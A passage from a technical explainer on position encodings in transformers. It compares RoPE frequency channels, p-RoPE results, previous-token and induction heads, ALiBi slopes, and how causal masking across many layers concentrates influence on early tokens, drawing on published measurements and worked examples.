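| 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The fastest channel can distinguish adjacent tokens, but it detects content poorly because an identical key one token further back can get a completely different score. The slowest channel gives a key almost the same score anywhere within roughly the nearest thousand tokens, so it can detect content but provides very little information about position.

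### Where Gemma 7B puts its norms

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths, or norms, of each channel's query and key arrows in Gemma 7B to find out which channels a trained model relies on, since these lengths limit what a channel can add to the score. They ran the model on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the norms over the 16 heads in each layer.

The slow channels had much larger norms than the rest in every layer. Fast channels had noticeable norms mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads had unusually large norms in their fast channels, and both attend to a fixed offset whatever the tokens are. Many heads also had narrow bands, where a few slow channels had very large norms and the others around them had small ones. Barbero and colleagues conjecture that the model uses these bands to match content.

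The pattern was almost the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. It was absent from the value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, so rotation probably causes it.

Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a context of 128,000 tokens, also had larger norms in its slow channels. Gemma's bands begin at a frequency of about 0.0006. Llama's begin at 500,000^(−40/64), which is about 0.0003, although the paper gives it as roughly 0.0001. About a fifth of Gemma's channels are slower than the frequency where its bands begin, compared with three eighths of Llama's. Barbero and colleagues think the larger base gives Llama more channels that are slow enough to be useful.

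Llama's context is 16 times as long as Gemma's, yet the frequency at which its bands start is lower by only a factor of about two. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that a model's use of frequencies reflects the distances between related tokens in its training data, and that a wider spread of distances favours slower channels. This could explain the small difference in frequency if most related tokens in Llama's training data were far less than 128,000 tokens apart, because the model would then have gained little from relying only on its slowest channels.

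A channel can have a large norm without affecting attention. If it adds the same amount to every key's score, the softmax gives the same attention weights as it would without that channel.

### A slow channel in the apostrophe head

Gemma's apostrophe head, which attends to the opening marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe, shows what a slow band can do. Barbero and colleagues give typical vectors for the channel in its band, which has a frequency of about 0.0002:

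- query of an ordinary token: (−4.1, 11.3)
- key of an ordinary token: (11.2, −3.5)
- key of the opening marker: (−2.5, 1.3)

Multiplying query by key and dividing by 16, the square root of Gemma's 256 coordinates, gives −5.3 for an ordinary key and 1.6 for the marker. Alone, this gap of 6.9 would give the marker about 1,000 times the weight of any one ordinary token. But an apostrophe just before the query gets more weight than the marker, because the head's fast channels raise the apostrophe's score.

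The same channel barely responds to distance. We calculate from these vectors that an ordinary key at distance 10 gets an attention score only 0.13 higher than an identical key at distance 100, which gives it 1.14 times the attention weight.

### Why slow channels fail in long texts

Over Gemma's full context of 8,192 tokens, this channel turns by about a quarter of a circle, which isn't enough to disturb the default, but in a longer text it would turn far enough to do so. If the vectors stayed the same, an ordinary key near the start of the text would get more from this channel than the marker once the query was about 12,000 tokens away. At a distance of nearly 20,000 tokens, an ordinary key would get 8.8, while the marker can never get more than 2.1.

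Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this for a head with a single rotary channel (Theorem 6.1). If the text is long enough, the head can't keep nearly all its attention on a target token wherever that token appears.

The proof relies on the fact that a rotary frequency never divides a full turn exactly, so the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every possible angle as the distance grows. In a long text, the target's score would be negative at some distance, and some other token's score would be positive at another. Swapping tokens into those places leaves the target without the highest score, and a key that doesn't have the highest score can't get more than half of the attention. A head without rotation avoids the problem because moving a token doesn't change its score.

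The theorem doesn't specify how long the text must be for the failure to occur, and that length may be far beyond any the model will process. It also covers only one channel, a case Barbero and colleagues consider informative because the bands often consist of a single frequency.

This gives a reason to raise the base even if attention doesn't decay with distance. With a base of 10,000, the slowest channel would complete about two turns in Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context. With a base of 500,000, it turns only about 18 degrees, so a matching key keeps nearly the same score throughout the context.

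### Stopping the slowest rotations

If slow channels carry content, rotating them is unhelpful, and removing the rotation should do no harm. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the channels and sets the frequencies of the others to zero. It is ordinary RoPE at p = 1 and NoPE at p = 0. With p = 0.75 and a base of 10,000, channels that would have frequencies of 0.001 or lower do not rotate.

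The table gives the perplexity of 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on held-out text, where lower is better. Each model was trained from scratch on sequences of 8,192 tokens, using either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
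| 0.75-RoPE | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated instead | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Partial RoPE, 0.75 | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |

0.75-RoPE did best on both datasets, but it improved on ordinary RoPE by only 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2. Moving from NoPE to RoPE gave improvements of 8% and 3%. The paper gives one figure for each model and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so 0.75-RoPE's gain could be noise. The results support the weaker claim that the slowest channels don't need to rotate, at least at this context length. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger benefit in long contexts but lacked the resources to test it.

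In 0.25-RoPE, only channels with frequencies above 0.1 rotate, yet on Wikipedia the model gets 83% of the improvement that ordinary RoPE makes over NoPE. Gemma 7B puts little of its norm in these channels, so a channel's average norm is a poor measure of how much its rotation matters. A few heads that use fast channels to track word order may account for most of the improvement.

Wertheimer and colleagues later proposed a related design, RoPE-ID, which applies fast rotation to some channels and none to the others. They tested it in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on two sets of long-context tasks, and reported that it lets attention layers handle inputs longer than those in training.

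### Switching off fast and slow channels

Norms only limit how much a channel can contribute, so disabling channels and seeing what changes is a more direct test. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) first used an artificial task. They trained sets of query, key and value vectors, with or without RoPE, so that each query would retrieve its own value from a random selection of key-value pairs.

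In models trained with RoPE, the query and key vectors developed small values in the fast channels. Removing those channels hardly affected the loss, while removing the slow channels raised it a lot. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE. The proposed explanation is that when the target can be at any distance, a fast channel can be at any angle, so no choice of query and key makes it contribute reliably to the attention score.

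They then studied three instruction-tuned language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They selected the heads that sent more than half of their attention from the question and answer back to the documents, and switched off some of the 128 coordinates in each, where two coordinates make one channel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three positions of the document with the answer.

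| Coordinates switched off | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

This is strong evidence that long-distance retrieval depends on slow channels. In Llama, the slowest 16 coordinates have frequencies of about 0.00001 or less, so within a few thousand tokens they behave almost as if they had no position encoding.

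Without those coordinates, Llama answered 52% of questions correctly when the right document came last, just before the question, but only 14% when it came first. OLMo's score fell less, from 56% to 42%. So in these two models, the slow channels matter most when the answer is far away. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored about 20% wherever the document was.

The experiment doesn't show that fast channels are useless in general, because Chiang and Yogatama disabled them only in heads that look far back.

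### Conflicting accounts of the frequencies

Other studies seem to disagree about what different frequencies do. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

*Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* measures how effectively a model uses each rotary dimension. It finds periodic patterns in Llama 4's RoPE layers but not in its layers without RoPE. These patterns appear across the whole range of frequencies. Weakening the dimensions with extreme entropy made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy.

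That is compatible with the collapse in accuracy that Chiang and Yogatama found, because their experiment completely removed the slowest dimensions of retrieval heads, while the entropy study chose dimensions by a different criterion and only weakened them. A model can have redundant dimensions at many frequencies and still depend on its slowest ones for retrieval.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, classify heads by how their attention scores change when the keys change places. A head behaves positionally if the scores stay with the positions, and symbolically if they move with the tokens. It can do both only if all the keys get the same score, and a head that nearly does both must give the keys nearly equal scores.

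One study tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families on a prompt with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. It divided the prompt into blocks, swapped pairs of blocks, and compared each block's average attention before and after the swap. It also computed the scores for each rotary channel separately.

Slow channels behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, which fits the findings from Gemma 7B. But in some heads the fastest channels scored high on both measures, so their attention was almost uniform. Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, found that the fastest channels produce the sharpest positional patterns.

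Block averaging probably explains much of this difference. The fastest channel completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, which is about the length of a statement about one person's favourite colour. Averaging over such a block hides which token in it received the attention. Most heads also have small norms in the fast channels, and a fast channel with a small norm gives nearly uniform attention when tested alone.

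In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) treat a head's attention weights along the text as a signal, and use "frequency" to mean how quickly that signal rises and falls, not the rotary frequency. In models such as Pythia 12B, 60–80% of the signal's power was in the low band, 15–25% in the middle band and 5–15% in the high band. Some heads specialised in local context and others in wide context, which they compare to wavelets, functions that describe a signal at several scales at once.

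The low band includes every pattern that takes eight tokens or more to repeat, which means a frequency of about 0.79 radians per token or less. Nearly all rotary channels are slower than that, so we can't tell from the result whether heads use the slow or fast ones. A head that attends to a single token also has power in all three bands, whichever channels it used to find the token.

The claim that different heads take on different roles is plausible and agrees with the other studies. The claim that RoPE alone produces this wavelet-like behaviour is weaker, because Ruscio and colleagues base it on a comparison between Llama, T5, BERT and GPT-2, which differ in much more than their position encodings.

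### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that, as the context grows, RoPE stops reliably favouring nearer positions over much farther ones. It also stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different one. The probability of each failure approaches one half. A larger base helps a head distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions.

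Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, extend this to heads whose channels have unequal amplitudes, as those of trained heads do. They define two kinds of failure.

Semantic reversal occurs when a change of position alone flips which of two keys scores higher. The definition places both keys at the same distance m from the query and subtracts one score from the other:

D(m) = score of preferred key at m − score of other key at m

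The preferred key is the one that scores higher at distance 0. Each distance where D(m) is negative counts as a reversal, and the reversal probability is the share of distances in the context that are reversals.

Positional insensitivity occurs when moving a key by one token hardly changes its score:

g(m) = |score at m + 1 − score at m| ÷ U

U is the square root of the sum of the squared channel amplitudes, so g doesn't depend on how large the head's vectors are. The head is insensitive at m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold. If a head uses only one channel, g can't exceed that channel's frequency. If that frequency is 0.0001, the head is insensitive at every m for any threshold above 0.0001.

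Fast channels reduce insensitivity but cause reversals. Over a long context, a channel that completes many turns makes a contribution to the attention score that averages close to zero and varies almost like random noise. Wu, Du and Peng show that the variance of the fast channels' combined contribution is about half the sum of their squared amplitudes.

For example, suppose the slow channels keep the preferred key ahead by 3 at every distance, and let A be the square root of the sum of the fast channels' squared amplitudes in D(m). If A is 3, the noise from the fast channels has a standard deviation of 2.1, and the order flips at about 8% of distances. This share rises to about 24% when A is 6 and 44% when A is 30. It approaches one half as A grows, as in the earlier proof.

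As the context gets longer, more channels complete enough turns to count as fast, so fewer are left to keep the order stable. Wu, Du and Peng derive a maximum length beyond which a comparison between two given keys must fail in one of the two ways. The result holds under technical conditions and concerns one comparison in one head. Different heads could still do the two jobs, although Du and colleagues report that many heads and layers aren't enough to overcome the limits they prove.

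To see which failure matters in practice, Wu, Du and Peng recorded queries and keys while Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ran 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. They kept the vectors fixed, varied the distance, and ranked the settings by their relative susceptibility to each failure. Reasoning tasks tended towards semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys towards positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66, but differed on tasks that involve finding the item next to a target, which ranked among the three most reversal-prone settings for Qwen and between 34th and 38th for Llama.

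Wu, Du and Peng then used the ranking to decide how to adjust the fast channels in selected heads, without retraining. They weakened the fast channels or stopped their rotation for the more reversal-prone half of the settings, and strengthened them for the other half. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points respectively.

These figures overstate the improvement a user could expect. Each is the best result from several adjustment strengths, chosen and measured on the same examples, so some of the improvement comes from selection. In about a third of the settings, even the best adjustment didn't help. The large gains still suggest that some heads balance fast and slow channels poorly for particular tasks.

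### The effect on two equal matches

A head that matches content through very slow channels has almost no recency preference of its own. With a total amplitude of 10 at a frequency of 0.0002, the scores of our matches at distances 10 and 100 can differ by at most 0.18, so neither match can get more than 1.2 times the other's weight. Even ALiBi's flattest head separates their scores by 0.35. At Llama 3.1's slowest frequency, about 0.0000025, the largest possible gap is 0.002. The head will blend the two values unless something else separates the keys, such as a faster channel or a difference in content that earlier layers introduced.

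This applies to distances that are small compared with the channel's full turn. At a frequency of 0.0002, matches at distances 10 and 10,000 could differ by as much as 17, and the phase determines which is larger.

Urrutia and colleagues used a small task to test directly how a head's rotary frequencies affect what it can do. In this "partial induction" task, a symbol occurs at least twice with different numbers attached, and the model must return the number from the last occurrence. They prove that a simple one-layer model can't do this if its head behaves purely positionally or purely symbolically. In their experiments, a head with one rotary channel also failed, but a head with two succeeded when one channel didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly enough.

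The unrotated channel can find the matches, and the rotating channel can break ties between them by favouring the most recent. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a tie-breaking channel with frequency 0.003 and phase 0 turns by just under half a circle, so its score keeps falling as distance grows. With amplitude 10, it gives a match at distance 10 a score 0.44 higher than one at distance 100, or about 1.6 times the weight. As with ALiBi, this penalises distant matches. A match at the start of the text gets nearly 20 less from this channel than a non-match at the query's own position, so the content channel must favour the match by more than that for it to receive more weight.

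## Previous-token heads under each encoding

A tie-breaking channel ranks matches that a head has found by their content. A previous-token head ignores content and puts nearly all its attention on the token just before the query. In the definition that Barbero and colleagues use, a head can learn this pattern if, for any small number ε and any maximum text length, some setting of its weights gives the previous token more than 1 − ε of the attention at every position. (The first token has no previous token, so it can attend only to itself.)

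Attending to the previous token is different from preferring recent tokens. The causal mask lets a token attend to itself, so the nearest key is the query's own, at distance 0. A head with a recency preference scores that key higher than an identical one at distance 1. A previous-token head must score distance 1 above both distance 0 and every greater distance. With the query at position 1,000, it attends to position 999 and gives almost no weight to our matches at 990 and 900.

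Under a strict mask, which hides the query's own token, a strong enough recency preference would make a head attend to the previous token, as it does for the rightmost heads that Jerad and colleagues study.

### The induction circuit

Previous-token heads matter mainly because induction heads depend on them. Suppose a model reads "Ada Park met Ben. Ada" and has to predict the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it:

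| Position | Token | Information the head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Park | comes after "Ada" |
| 3 | met | comes after "Park" |
| 4 | Ben | comes after "met" |
| 5 | . | comes after "Ben" |
| 6 | Ada | comes after "." |

In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 6 matches keys containing "comes after 'Ada'". Only position 2 has such a key, so the head attends there and copies "Park", which makes "Park" a more likely prediction. Without the previous-token head, the induction head would match on content, attend to the first "Ada" and copy "Ada" instead.

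If the text also contained "Ada Cole", two keys would match the induction head's query equally well, creating the same kind of tie as in our running example.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sequences of 30 tokens. A special token appears partway through and again at the end, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. Two-layer attention models scored 100%. Two types of state-space model scored 36% and 7%, where guessing would score 5%.

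A new state-space layer called H3 also scored 100%. One of its components shifts a list of stored inputs by one place at each token, so the previous token is always available. H3 also multiplies signals to compare tokens, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Building the head with rotary embeddings

Barbero and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.3 that a single RoPE head can learn the previous-token pattern. They give every token the same key and every token the same query, so content plays no part. As in their proof that a score can peak at any distance, the key starts ahead of the query in each channel, here by one token's worth of rotation. RoPE then turns the query at position 1,000 by 1,000 steps and the key at position 999 by 999 steps, so the two end up pointing the same way. The score is

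sum over channels of amplitude × cos(frequency × (distance − 1))

The cosines all equal 1 only at distance 1, so in a text of limited length, the second-highest score is lower than the highest by some fixed fraction. Increasing the norms of the query and key vectors widens this gap and can bring the previous token's attention weight as close to 1 as we like. If the query equals the key instead, the score peaks at distance 0, and the head attends mainly to the current token.

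The proof works with a single channel, but the vectors may have to be enormous. In the fastest channel, which turns 1 radian per token, with an amplitude of 10, the previous token scores 10 and gets 99 times the weight of each token next to it, which scores 5.4. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, and cos(44) is about 0.9998, so the token 44 positions further back, at distance 45, scores 9.998 and gets almost the same weight as the previous token.

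An amplitude of about 29,000 would give the previous token 99 times the weight of that false peak. In a text of more than 711 tokens, the amplitude would have to be about 2.5 billion, because 710 radians is even closer to a whole number of turns.

Adding more channels solves this much more efficiently. The table shows scores as a fraction of the score at distance 1, for a head with 128 coordinates, equal amplitudes and a base of 10,000.

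| Channels used | Distances 0 and 2 | Distance 45 | Distance 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest only (1 radian) | 0.54 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |
| Fastest three (1, 0.866 and 0.750) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Fastest eight | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

Adding the second and third channels cuts the false peak at distance 45 to 0.64 but leaves a high one at distance 51, where all three channels are again fairly close to whole turns. Eight channels lower both peaks, but the slower channels barely change from one token to the next, so they also raise the scores of the previous token's immediate neighbours. With eight channels, the total amplitude must be about 22 to give the previous token 99 times the weight of the query's own token, compared with 10 for the fastest channel alone.

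### Positional heads in trained RoPE models

The two first-layer heads in Gemma 7B that rely on fast channels are head 5, which attends to the query's own token, and head 8, which attends to the previous one. To see how closely they follow the construction, Barbero and colleagues compared each head's scores with the highest score possible for vectors of the same length, which occurs when the vectors align perfectly after rotation.

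For most tokens in a short example, head 5's score for the query's own token was 70–81% of that maximum and at least 35 higher than its score for the previous token. In head 8, the previous token scored between 14 and 35, and the query's own token scored between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap between the two was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times as much weight.

Barbero and colleagues call the learned construction "strikingly similar" to theirs. That seems accurate for head 5 but overstated for head 8, whose previous-token scores reached only 18–45% of the maximum. They attribute the difference to the more complicated rotation that head 8 must learn. A head can still attend sharply without perfect alignment if the score for one key is far enough above the scores for the others.

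It is less clear why a model would learn an own-token head, since each layer already adds its output to the vector it received. Barbero and colleagues also found such heads in the last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and suggest the heads might be a flaw of training.

The construction also requires different tokens to have nearly the same query and key. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how trained models achieve this. They searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the token at a fixed offset, averaged over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. All three models had such heads for offsets below five tokens.

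Before rotation, either the queries or the keys of different tokens in these heads pointed in almost the same direction. On average, a single direction accounted for over 90% of their total squared length, a larger share than in other heads. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, this happens because all token embeddings share a component, which the heads' query and key matrices pick out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect in Qwen to large bias vectors, which the model adds to every query and key.

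With random tokens in place of the prompts, most of the heads kept at least half of their average attention at the same offset, and many gave it more than before. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on nearby words being related. Stopping the rotation of a few fast channels weakened the pattern most, while doing the same to slow channels had the least effect.

A true previous-token head gives nearly all of its attention to the previous token. The 10% threshold is far lower, so the search also included heads that favour an offset less strongly. With a much lower threshold, Cheng and colleagues found heads that favour offsets of more than 1,000 tokens, but these heads gave that offset only about 0.1% of their attention.

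They also prove that training can produce a previous-token head in the first layer of a small two-layer transformer. The proof assumes that all embeddings share a component, and it restricts the first layer's queries and keys to that component. It also assumes that the sum of the fast channels' cosines is nearly constant at every offset except the peak. These assumptions build in much of the result, so the proof is better evidence of how training produces the pattern than of whether it would do so in an unrestricted model.

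### Combining an offset with content

A RoPE head's preference for a particular offset can also depend on content. If only certain tokens have keys with large vectors in the fast channels, only those tokens get a large bonus for being at the right distance.

Gemma's apostrophe head appears to work this way. Barbero and colleagues report that an apostrophe directly before the query scores about 7, the start-of-text marker about 2, and other keys between 0 and −12. The gap of about 5 gives the apostrophe about 148 times the weight of the marker.

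The head needs both the right content and the right offset. If the only apostrophes in our running example were at positions 990 and 900, neither would be next to the query at 1,000, and the head would attend to the opening marker. It therefore has no useful preference between two earlier apostrophes, even though its content is specific and its offset is short.

### Learned position vectors

With learned position vectors, a first-layer head can use the position–position term of its score to attend to the previous token. Training has to make the query at position i match the position part of the key at i − 1.

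A previous-token head is simplest to build with one-hot position vectors, which have a 1 in the coordinate for their own position and 0 elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues note that some theoretical studies of induction heads use these vectors. The query matrix moves the 1 back by one coordinate, so the query at position 1,000 matches only the key at position 999. If the match scores 11.5 and every other key scores 0, the previous token gets 99% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens.

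The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 positions but only 64 coordinates per head, so its position vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another inside the head. But because of the helix in those vectors, one fixed rotation and shift moves every point back by one step, so the head doesn't have to learn each pair of positions separately.

However, a circle that turns slowly separates neighbouring tokens as poorly as a slow rotary channel does. If it completed one turn every 1,000 tokens, the cosine would drop by only 0.00002 one token away from its peak. A head that attends sharply to the previous token would need position features that change faster. GPT-2's most local first-layer heads spread their attention over the last few tokens, which is at least consistent with this difficulty.

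### Without a position encoding

Barbero and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that a NoPE head can't learn either pattern by itself. Their proof is a three-token example in which the last two tokens are identical, so each must get less than half of the attention.

The failure is harmless in that example because two copies of a token also have identical value vectors in the first layer, so the head's output is the same however it divides weight between them. Changing the word order shows the problem better. With the query at "c", a first-layer NoPE head gives "a" the same weight in "a b c" as in "b a c", and likewise "b". A previous-token head would have to give nearly all its attention to "b" in the first text and to "a" in the second, which the NoPE head cannot do because neither weight changes.

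In Urrutia and colleagues' terms, a NoPE head always behaves symbolically, while a head whose keys are all identical, as in the RoPE construction, behaves positionally.

Barbero and colleagues stress that this result covers only a head in isolation. Later layers can use position information that earlier layers derived from the causal mask. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs an induction head this way in three layers. The first layer recovers each token's absolute position, the second contains a previous-token head, and the third finds the match. The construction needs one more layer than the usual circuit and assumes a strict causal mask. Gemma 7B, by contrast, has a previous-token head in its first layer, where only RoPE can supply the order of the tokens.

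### ALiBi's peak at the wrong token

ALiBi's distance penalty is zero at the query's own token and equal to the slope at the previous one, so the positional term always favours the query's own token over the previous one. If all tokens have equal content scores and the slope is 1/2, the query's own token gets 39% of the attention in a long text, the previous token 24% and the one before that 14%.

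Changing the slope doesn't help, because the previous token's share of the weight never exceeds one quarter in a long text with equal content. If r = exp(−slope) is the factor by which the weight falls with each token, the query's own token gets a share of 1 − r and the previous token gets r × (1 − r). A steeper slope takes weight from distant tokens but gives most of it to the query's own token. T5's learned distance terms don't have this limit, because training can give distance 1 a much higher number than distance 0.

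An ALiBi head therefore needs content scores that favour the previous token. At slope 1/2, the previous token's content score must be 0.5 higher than the current token's to tie with it, and 5.1 higher to get 99 times its weight. A head can do this by making every token a bad match for itself. Suppose a query and key from the same token have a content score of −10, and those from different tokens have a score of 0. If the tokens in a passage are all different, the current token then gets almost no weight.

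Even so, the previous token gets only 39% of the attention at slope 1/2, because the tokens before it still receive the rest. The steepest slopes Schröder and colleagues list are 0.71 for the 560-million-parameter BLOOM and 0.92 for Falcon-RW 7B, which would raise the previous token's share to 51% and 60%. Reaching 99% would take a slope of 4.6, but default slopes are always below 1.

This method fails on runs of identical tokens in the first layer, where copies of a token have identical keys. In the text "a b b b", with the query at the last "b", all three copies of "b" get the same −10, so their order depends only on the penalty, and the query's own token still scores higher than the previous one. At slope 1/2, "a" scores −1.5 and gets over 99.9% of the attention, so the head copies "a" when it should copy "b".

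Later layers are less restricted, because tokens that look identical at the input can acquire different keys once earlier heads have mixed in context. The induction circuit may also work without a sharp previous-token head. Suppose a first-layer ALiBi head with slope 1/2 adds a mixture to each token's vector, with 39% from the token itself, 24% from the previous token and 14% from the one before that. The vector also contains the token's own embedding separately, so if we ignore normalisation, a later head's key matrix can subtract the 39% share. This leaves a mixture of earlier tokens in which the previous one is the largest part.

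In a long text that includes "Ada Park met Ben. Ada", the key at "Park" would then contain about 1.65 times as much of "Ada" as the key at "met". Larger query and key vectors could turn this difference into a large score gap. Such a circuit is therefore possible, but this doesn't show that trained ALiBi models use it.

We found no published measurements of previous-token heads in trained ALiBi models. Barbero and colleagues suggested studying ALiBi's attention patterns as future work. The closest measurement is in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026). Schallon examined every head in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, recording how evenly each head spread its attention and how much went to the first token.

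Between 31% and 44% of the heads gave most of their attention to the first token. In the models with 16 heads per layer, these heads were concentrated among the last seven in each layer. Schallon attributes this to steep distance penalties, but by his formula the last seven heads have the flattest slopes, from 1/32 down to 1/256. Flat slopes are a more plausible explanation, because a head can attend to a distant first token more easily when the penalty is small.

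Schallon classified most of the steep heads, where previous-token attention is most likely, as healthy, meaning that the first token gets no more than half of a head's attention. The rest could go to the query's own token, the previous token or any other, and his two measures don't show which.

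## How the causal mask and depth favour early tokens

Many heads in the BLOOM models give most of their attention to the first token. But early tokens can gain influence over several layers even when no head favours them, because their information can reach the end of the text by more routes, as in the earlier example with three tokens.

### Counting paths

A path is a route from an input token to the last token's final vector, with one step per layer. Each step can stay at the same position or move forward, but the causal mask blocks backward steps.

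With four tokens and two layers, information from token 1 can be at any of the four positions after the first layer, so it has four paths to position 4. Information from token 4 has to stay where it is, so it has only one. The last column gives each token's share of the final vector at position 4 if every query spreads its attention evenly.

| Token | Position after layer 1 | Paths to token 4 | Share of influence |
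|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 52% |
| 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6% |

A path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it. Token 1 has 40% of the paths but 52% of the influence, because it can attend only to itself in the first layer. The path that stays at position 1 in that layer therefore has weight 1 × 1/4, while the path from token 1 through position 3 has weight 1/3 × 1/4.

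Wu and colleagues give the general count:

number of paths = (layers − 1 + distance)! ÷ ((layers − 1)! × distance!)

With two layers, the number of paths is distance + 1, so our matches at distances 10 and 100 have 11 and 101 paths to the query. If attention is even in both layers, the match at position 900 has 9.6 times as much influence on the final vector at position 1,000 as the match at 990, although no head scores it higher. Both influences are tiny, at 0.011% for the match at 900 and 0.0011% for the match at 990.

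The query has little control over the indirect paths. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* points out that a token can reduce its own attention to an earlier token but can't separate out what other tokens have already absorbed from it. If the query at 1,000 gives no attention to position 900, information from 900 can still arrive through the 99 tokens in between, mixed with whatever else those tokens carry. Indirect influence therefore differs from cleanly retrieving the match's value.

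### Collapse onto the first token

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 describes what happens as the number of layers grows. They multiply the attention weights through all the layers to get each input token's share of influence, and prove that the first token's share approaches 100% at every position. For any later position j, the share is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1) × ε)^(layers − 1)

Here C is a constant below 1, and ε is a lower limit on the attention weight of any visible token.

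The theorem assumes a fixed bound on the size of the query and key matrices in every layer, and on the accumulated products of the value matrices. The attention scores are therefore bounded, so the softmax always gives every visible token some weight. The model has one head per layer, no position encoding, and no residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

The first token gains the most influence because weight collects there as we trace the last token's information back through the layers. At each layer, some of the weight moves to earlier tokens, and the causal mask stops it from moving to later ones. The first token attends only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there.

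The bound guarantees only a very slow collapse. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose scores can differ by 10, ε could be as small as 0.000000045, and the bound for position 2 would take about 15 million layers to halve. With even attention, however, the backward trace from position 1,000 reaches the first token after 8.5 layers on average. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together would have about 0.00002% of the influence, so a trained model that worked like this could hardly use its input.

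Limiting how far back each token can attend slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. If every layer reaches back at most 100 tokens, information from the first token takes ten layers to reach position 1,001, but Wu and colleagues prove that it still eventually dominates. If the first several tokens form a prefix that every token can attend to, including the prefix tokens themselves, the influence collapses onto the whole prefix.

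### ALiBi's penalty against the number of paths

ALiBi favours the nearer of two equal matches in a single layer, so it works against the advantage of early tokens. The steps of any path between two tokens add up to the same distance, which means that every path has the same total penalty, slope × distance. Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 says that a token's influence is proportional, up to constant factors, to

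number of paths × exp(−slope × distance)

As distance grows, the number of paths rises and the exponential falls. One more token of distance multiplies the number of paths by (layers − 1 + distance) ÷ distance, and the exponential by exp(−slope). Influence peaks where these two changes cancel, at a distance of about

layers ÷ (exp(slope) − 1)

For 32 layers, this is about 49 tokens at slope 1/2 and about 8,200 at slope 1/256. (The exact formula uses layers − 1 instead of layers, which gives 48 and 7,900.) In a text shorter than about 7,900 tokens, the flat heads' influence would be greatest at the start.

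If all content is equal, an ALiBi head attends on average 1 ÷ (exp(slope) − 1) tokens back, which is 1.5 tokens at slope 1/2. Each layer adds the same average distance, so 32 layers reach back 49 tokens. For a model with the eight default slopes, we calculate an average of 63 tokens per layer, or about 2,000 over 32 layers.

Depth can reverse which of our two matches has more influence. In one layer at slope 1/2, the match 10 tokens back gets practically all of their combined weight. After 32 such layers, the match 100 tokens back has about 28 times the influence of the nearer one, because many more paths through the layers lead to it. Both have very little influence, since most of it comes from tokens between 30 and 70 positions back.

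These figures assume that content is neutral. The theorem's constant factors allow for differences in content, and over many layers the effect of those differences can be far larger than that of position. If one path's content score is higher by 1 at each of 32 layers, its weight relative to the others can grow by a factor of about 79 trillion.

### The rotary version

For RoPE, Wu and colleagues assume, as in their single-layer lemma, that heads use only the slowest channel and that queries and keys start nearly aligned. Theorem 4.7 then gives an influence proportional to

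number of paths × exp(−c × frequency² × distance²)

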